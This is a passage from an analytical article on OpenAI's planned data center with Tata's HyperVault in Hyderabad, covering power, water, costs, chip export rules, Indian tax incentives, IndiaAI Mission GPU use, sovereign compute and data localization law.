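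OpenAI could help by using less power when demand is particularly high. On 5 November it promised to do this at its data centers, and repeated an earlier promise to pay in full for their electricity and grid upgrades (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Those promises came two days after US elections in which data centers were a major issue, and Deutscher's article does not mention India. Reducing load is also easier for training, which can pause, than for answering users in India, many of whom are awake during the evening peak. Outages will still occur, so the site will need its own backup power, usually batteries for the first minutes and then diesel generators.

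### What "water-neutral" would have to mean

How much water a data center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. The usual measure, water usage effectiveness, is liters of water per kWh of electricity used for computing. At one liter per kWh, a computing load of 1 GW would use 24 million liters a day, and 100 MW would use 2.4 million.

HyperVault plans liquid cooling in Hyderabad, but its water use will depend largely on how the heat leaves the building. The liquid that carries heat away from the chips can circulate in a closed loop for years. The heat can then be released through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or through dry coolers and chillers, which save water but use more electricity, especially in hot weather. A low water figure may therefore come with a higher PUE.

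"Water-neutral" usually means that a company returns as much water as it consumes, for instance by treating wastewater or refilling aquifers. Outsiders would need meter readings for incoming and outgoing water, by source and season, to test the claim. Water that HyperVault returned to another river basin during the monsoon would not help a neighborhood whose wells run dry in May. TCS has promised only "design principles", and a site could follow those without being water-neutral.

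In the European Union, operators of data centers above 500 kW must report their total and drinking-water use to a European database every year, according to Stan (2026), in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*. OpenAI's first phase in India is 200 times that threshold, but Indian operators have no equivalent duty, although India does have official standards for measuring water use, PUE and carbon emissions, and rules on groundwater extraction. According to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026), India also has no binding national policy framework for data centers, and 15 states have their own policies instead.

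### Why $7.4 billion is not the full price

HyperVault and its partners expect to spend up to $7.4 billion on their 1 GW data center in Hyderabad, while the Reuters story in ThePrint put the typical cost of a data center that size at $35 billion to $50 billion. The most likely explanation for the difference is that HyperVault's figure covers the building, power and cooling, while the Reuters figure also includes the computers.

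The arithmetic mostly supports this. Racks like the GB200 have reportedly sold for around $3 million each. A 1 GW site would hold 6,700 to 8,300 of them, depending on its PUE, at a total cost of $20 billion to $25 billion. That would explain most of the gap if the full cost is $35 billion, and about half if it is $50 billion. Newer, more expensive chips, along with storage and extra networking, could account for much of the rest. Building is also cheap in India. Rhodium ranks Mumbai as the world's second-cheapest major data-center hub to build in, after Shanghai.

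The $7.4 billion may cover more than construction. The regulatory filing quoted in The Pioneer describes it as the cost "to build and manage" the campus, and it works out at ₹70 crore per megawatt, well above HyperVault's earlier estimate of ₹45 crore before interest.

At the same price per rack, GPUs for the first 100 MW would cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion, about as much as TCS and TPG have committed to all of HyperVault. The tenant would normally supply the GPUs. The building would cost about $740 million at the Hyderabad rate, so the tenant's side would have to put in roughly three times as much as the landlord and replace the chips long before the building.

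If OpenAI wrote off $20 billion to $25 billion of GPUs over five years, the expense would be $4 billion to $5 billion a year, around six times the electricity bill for 1 GW in Telangana. OpenAI gave energy costs as a reason for pausing its UK project, but in India, waiting a year for a grid connection after paying for the chips would cost it far more than a high tariff.

### Getting the chips into India

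In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule, which never took effect, that would have let India, like most countries, import only about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027 without special authorization. OpenAI's first 100 MW would have used up the whole country's allowance, since it involves about as many GPUs and they are newer and faster than the H100.

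The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, but older controls remained. Under those, exporters need a license to send the most advanced chips to China and certain other countries, or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. They generally don't need one to send those chips to an American or Indian company in India. Rhodium described India in October 2026 as central to American AI export strategy, which suggests that the US government still wants such sales to go ahead. But the government could change the terms again before anyone orders chips for the other 900 MW.

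Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips may rent computing in India instead, and Rhodium noted that gaps in the US controls still allow this. Such rentals could create pressure for tighter rules. If Washington closed the gaps, companies renting out GPUs in India would have to check their customers more carefully. OpenAI would be less affected if it used all of its capacity for its own models.

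### Tax breaks and state concessions

On 1 February 2026, less than three weeks before OpenAI and Tata announced their agreement, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that run cloud and AI services from Indian data centers. These companies would have to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, according to PYMNTS's *India Proposes 20-Year Tax Holiday for Cloud Companies*. If a related company owns the data center, the tax authorities would accept a profit of 15% on its costs without dispute.

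OpenAI looks like the kind of company the tax holiday is meant for. Without the holiday, a foreign company with servers in India might worry that the government would claim tax on part of its worldwide profits. The holiday removes that worry, though it saves the company no money until it has profits to tax. HyperVault is an Indian company unrelated to OpenAI, so it would presumably pay tax as usual on the rent it receives.

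Supporters of the tax holiday say India needs it to compete. Malaysia, Japan and Vietnam offer stronger policy support and more reliable power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India dangles long tax holiday to woo global cloud giants*. In the same article, the chairman of the property consultancy Anarock predicts that the reseller rule will create jobs. Rhodium also found that a typical data center in India needs 30 to 40 separate approvals and that buying land remains difficult. Investors still committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centers in the year before Rhodium's study, though some might have invested without a tax break because construction is so cheap.

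The states add concessions on land, power and duties, and the case for these is weaker. *India Data Center Safe Harbor Shows US States Must Stop Handouts*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, argues that data-center subsidies bring a burst of construction work but few lasting jobs, while raising the cost of local infrastructure. It advises American states to tie tax breaks to enforceable commitments, such as grid upgrades. According to The Pioneer, Telangana beat five other states to win the HyperVault campus in Hyderabad, which the state government and TCS expect to create about 7,000 direct and indirect jobs. That is ₹10 crore of investment, or more than $1 million, for each job. The article does not list what Telangana offered in return.

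Rhodium expects state governments to cause trouble before the national government does. It considers the tax holiday comparatively secure, but says state incentives depend on promises of jobs that the industry cannot keep, at a time when jobs are scarce and state budgets are strained. It predicts that local opposition will grow if data centers take land, water and power mainly to serve customers abroad. A first phase of 100 MW could be running before any state changes its terms, but HyperVault and OpenAI may have to negotiate worse terms for the other 900 MW, which would come later.

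## Sovereign compute and the location of data

OpenAI presented its agreement with Tata as "the foundation for India's sovereign AI infrastructure". Sovereign compute usually means computing capacity that a country controls, but people disagree about what counts as control. The Indian government has its own scheme for building such capacity, the IndiaAI Mission, which works very differently from the Tata agreement.

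### The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. About ₹4,568 crore (44%) was for computing capacity, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Most of the GPUs belong to private companies, which bid to supply them at an hourly price and keep them in their own data centers. Approved users rent them at a discount that the Mission pays for. The 14 winning bidders include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Yotta and Tata Communications, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Tata Communications is part of the Tata Group, which also supplies OpenAI through another company.

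Start-ups, researchers, universities and government bodies can apply. The Mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026, including 78 with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Users pay about ₹65 (about 70 US cents) per GPU-hour. Winning bids in the first three rounds averaged nearly ₹115, so the Mission seems to cover a little over 40% of the price.

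The official count is 38,231 GPUs "onboarded", which means that a provider has agreed to supply them, but many may not be running. In mid-2025 the government reported more than 34,000 onboarded, but providers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The government does not appear to have published a newer figure for installations. India is aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026). The latest bidding round would add 10,000, bringing the total to less than half the target.

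OpenAI's first 100 MW could hold about 60,000 GPUs if all the power went to computing, more than one and a half times as many as the Mission has lined up in the whole country. They would also be newer, since most of the GPUs in the Mission's first round were Nvidia H100s. But Indian universities cannot apply for time on OpenAI's GPUs. The Mission rents out raw computing that users can train their own models on, while OpenAI would lease the whole 100 MW and sell access to its finished models. India's total stock of AI chips, counting both, would therefore be a poor measure of how much computing Indian researchers can use.

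In June 2025, OpenAI and the Mission launched an Indian version of OpenAI Academy, the company's education program. OpenAI promised teaching material, training for teachers, and credits for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, to 50 fellows or start-ups that the Mission would approve. OpenAI's announcement of the Tata agreement does not mention the Mission or reserve any of the 100 MW for it.

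### Idle GPUs and a GPU shortage

Rhodium Group concluded in October 2026 that India's domestic compute is "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates". The most detailed public figures come from a letter the Mission sent to its providers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng, a personal website, reproduces. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users. Those users were using 7,418, or 22% of the GPUs committed.

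The 22% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the total includes GPUs that providers had not yet installed. The share in use would be 43% of the 17,300 installed by mid-2025, or lower if providers had installed more by the time of the letter. Users were also running only 59% of the GPUs they had been given. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low usage to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

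The government's figure for approved computing time also looks low, but it almost certainly leaves out the biggest users. By August 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread over 38,231 GPUs, that is about ten days of use each. Yet in 2025 the Mission allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages, and that grant alone comes to about 18 million GPU-hours.

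Yet Indian founders also complain that they cannot get GPUs. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reports that some are ready to delay profitability to secure them. Both reports can be true, because Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and a company that needs many of the newest ones for years gains little from a pool of mostly older ones that it must apply to use. A small start-up may have access to cheap GPUs but no money to rent them or no model to train.

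Officials accept that demand is weak, and one told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government now plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest round and pass it on to users, so that providers no longer bear the risk of idle machines. It is also likely to encourage providers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world at unsubsidized rates, so part of India's sovereign compute may serve foreign companies.

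Rhodium expects the same of India's data centers generally. The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's site, because low demand for renting GPUs does not imply low demand for ChatGPT. One reason the Mission's GPUs are idle may be that start-ups have less need to rent hardware when they can pay OpenAI per request to use a finished model.

### Who would control what

A country can control computing in at least four ways. The machines can be located there, its companies can own them, its developers can control the models, and its courts can have the final say over the data. The Tata agreement places the machines in India and gives Indian companies partial ownership of them and Indian courts partial authority over the data, but it does not give Indian developers control of the models.

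HyperVault's data centers will be in India, where regulators can inspect them and the government can shut them down. TCS controls HyperVault, but an American investor owns part of it. Under the usual lease, the GPUs would belong to OpenAI or whoever finances them, so if OpenAI left, Tata would keep the building and its power and cooling systems but probably not the GPUs.

OpenAI alone decides which models run in India, what they cost and when to retire them. In September 2026, for example, it shut down its API for generating video. Neither OpenAI nor Tata has announced any arrangement for Tata to keep a copy of a model. The US government could also restrict access. Rhodium expects India to ask Washington for reliable access to the most advanced models in return for closer alignment, which suggests that hosting the servers does not guarantee that access.

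India and the United States would both have legal authority over data held in the Indian data center. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can demand data that a US company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Storing the data in India would still strengthen India's claim to jurisdiction. When ANI sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court, OpenAI argued in January 2025 that the court lacked jurisdiction, partly because the servers holding its training data were outside India. OpenAI would find it harder to make that argument about data on servers in India.

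Customers can limit what any court can obtain by having OpenAI keep less of their data. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect API customers with Zero Data Retention, a setting under which OpenAI generally does not keep prompts and answers, because there was nothing to preserve. Customers can also encrypt stored data with their own keys, but OpenAI requires API customers to hold or copy those keys in a service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also American companies, according to its documentation.

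The Mission gives India more control on most of these counts. Indian companies own most of the GPUs, and developers whose models the Mission supports keep the intellectual property. The government has also ordered its own system for a state data center in Delhi. The system's capacity is about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations per second), equivalent to roughly 1,100 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. But the Mission, like OpenAI, depends heavily on American chips.

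### Does the agreement make India more independent?

Supporters of the agreement argue that India gains capacity and skills it could not build as quickly alone. OpenAI promised "long-term domestic capability", and Tata's chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, said the partnership would "skill India's youth". The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had already welcomed OpenAI's willingness to collaborate. Their most concrete argument is that HyperVault, with OpenAI as its anchor tenant, could build large AI data centers and later rent them, or others like them, to Indian companies.

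Critics are more concerned with who provides the AI. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays on the Delhi summit, Singh points to a tension between India's ambitions for compute sovereignty and the many data-center investments that followed the summit. India says it wants to stay neutral between the United States and China, but Rhodium argues that a country cannot do so if it hosts foreign computing and deploys foreign models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Mumbai in 2024 that India "should not export data to import intelligence". Running OpenAI's models at HyperVault would reduce the data India exports, but India would still rely on a foreign company's AI.

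Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that India should invest in data for its many languages rather than in computing, because computing gets cheaper every year without government help and GPUs are outdated within a few years. The argument is about public spending, while OpenAI and Tata are using private money. But if Sahdev is right, the data center would give India computing power that it could soon buy for less.

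OpenAI's data center could weaken a selling point of Indian model developers, who can promise a bank or ministry that its data will stay in India. Once OpenAI can promise the same, they will have to compete on quality, price or command of Indian languages. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and the Mission is supporting 20 model proposals in all. But building a leading model from scratch has proved difficult. Rhodium notes that Chinese models are an attractive starting point for India's own, though building on them would replace one foreign dependence with another.

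In November 2026 Business Standard reported that the Indian government was likely to push for Indian models in critical sectors. OpenAI listed government work among the purposes of the Tata site, so under such a policy it could lose some of the customers for whom local capacity matters most.

The critics have the better case on independence. A data center in India can keep sensitive data in the country, but it would not protect Indian customers from losing access to a model if OpenAI withdrew it or the US government restricted it.

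### What Indian law requires

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, companies may send personal data abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country. Stricter rules for particular industries still apply.

Rules issued under the Act in November 2025 give the government two further powers. It can set conditions on making Indians' data available to foreign governments, which could bring a company into conflict with an order under the CLOUD Act. It can also designate large or sensitive users of data as "significant data fiduciaries" and forbid them from sending specified kinds of personal data abroad. As issued, the rules gave companies until May 2027 to comply with most of their duties. OpenAI's customers therefore have reason to prepare for localization even where no law yet requires it.

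The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, is stricter about payments. Since 2018 it has required payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of a cross-border transaction. In 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for failing to comply, a ban that lasted about a year. The rule covers storage, and under the bank's guidance companies can still process payments abroad if they delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.

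The securities regulator's 2023 framework for cloud services requires brokers, exchanges and other regulated firms to both store and process their cloud data in India. The IT ministry approves cloud providers for government work only if their services and data stay in the country. Keeping data in India does not always satisfy officials, though. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents.

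### What OpenAI already offers in India

An AI provider can promise to store data in India without promising to process it there. It can keep a customer's files in Mumbai but send each question to GPUs in Texas. OpenAI began to offer business customers storage in India in 2025, but it guaranteed the location of inference only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*.

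On 12 November 2026 OpenAI began offering local inference in India for one model, GPT-6 Luna, through its API. OpenAI would process requests, run the model and store supported content in India, according to *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026), a PTI news agency story in Business Standard. Nitin Bawankule, who runs OpenAI's business sales in India, said some companies had held back from using AI for important work because they needed their information processed in the country.

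To use OpenAI's India inference option, customers need the company's approval and must use Zero Data Retention, and they cannot use the tools that OpenAI hosts, according to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's documentation as of launch day. OpenAI's general terms for data residency add a 10% surcharge for recent models and do not cover account details, billing and usage statistics, which OpenAI may process anywhere. OpenAI wants the Tata site to run its most advanced models, but two of its more capable ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, have data residency only in the United States and Europe.

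Companies and universities can store their ChatGPT data in India, but OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists local inference only for Europe, the United States and the UAE. In those places, the guarantee covers only the work done on GPUs, so other steps, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may happen elsewhere.

OpenAI has not publicly named the data centers it uses for local inference in India. HyperVault is very unlikely to be the host, since it did not expect revenue that early. Amazon's cloud business had been running two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, in India for almost three months. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) describes a service that keeps requests within the country, at sites such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. That service runs on Amazon's own infrastructure. For its own offer, OpenAI may be using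 Amazon, another cloud company or a smaller leased site.

### How much capacity these needs require

Indian businesses could therefore run OpenAI's models inside the country before HyperVault had opened a site for it. Keeping data in India requires some GPUs there, but no particular number. A single rack of 72 B200s has enough memory for a model with several trillion parameters. A few such racks, with spares at a second site, could meet the legal needs of a first group of banks and ministries. OpenAI would need more racks as demand grew, but 100 MW can power more than 800.

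Running ChatGPT locally for all its users in India would take far more computing capacity. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's total capacity in 2025 at about 1.9 GW, including training. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. India's 100 million would be an eighth of them, and an eighth of 1.9 GW is about 240 MW. Inference for Indian users probably needed much less, because training takes up a large part of the total and many Indians use free or cheap versions. On those figures, OpenAI's first 100 MW could have handled a large share of Indian use, perhaps all of it.

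Demand in India could still outgrow 100 MW, because use is growing quickly and AI agents that work for hours need much more computing than a chatbot answering questions. But to fill a gigawatt, OpenAI would need Indian demand several times higher than in 2025, or would have to use the site to train models or serve other countries. India's data rules do not require a site anywhere near that size.
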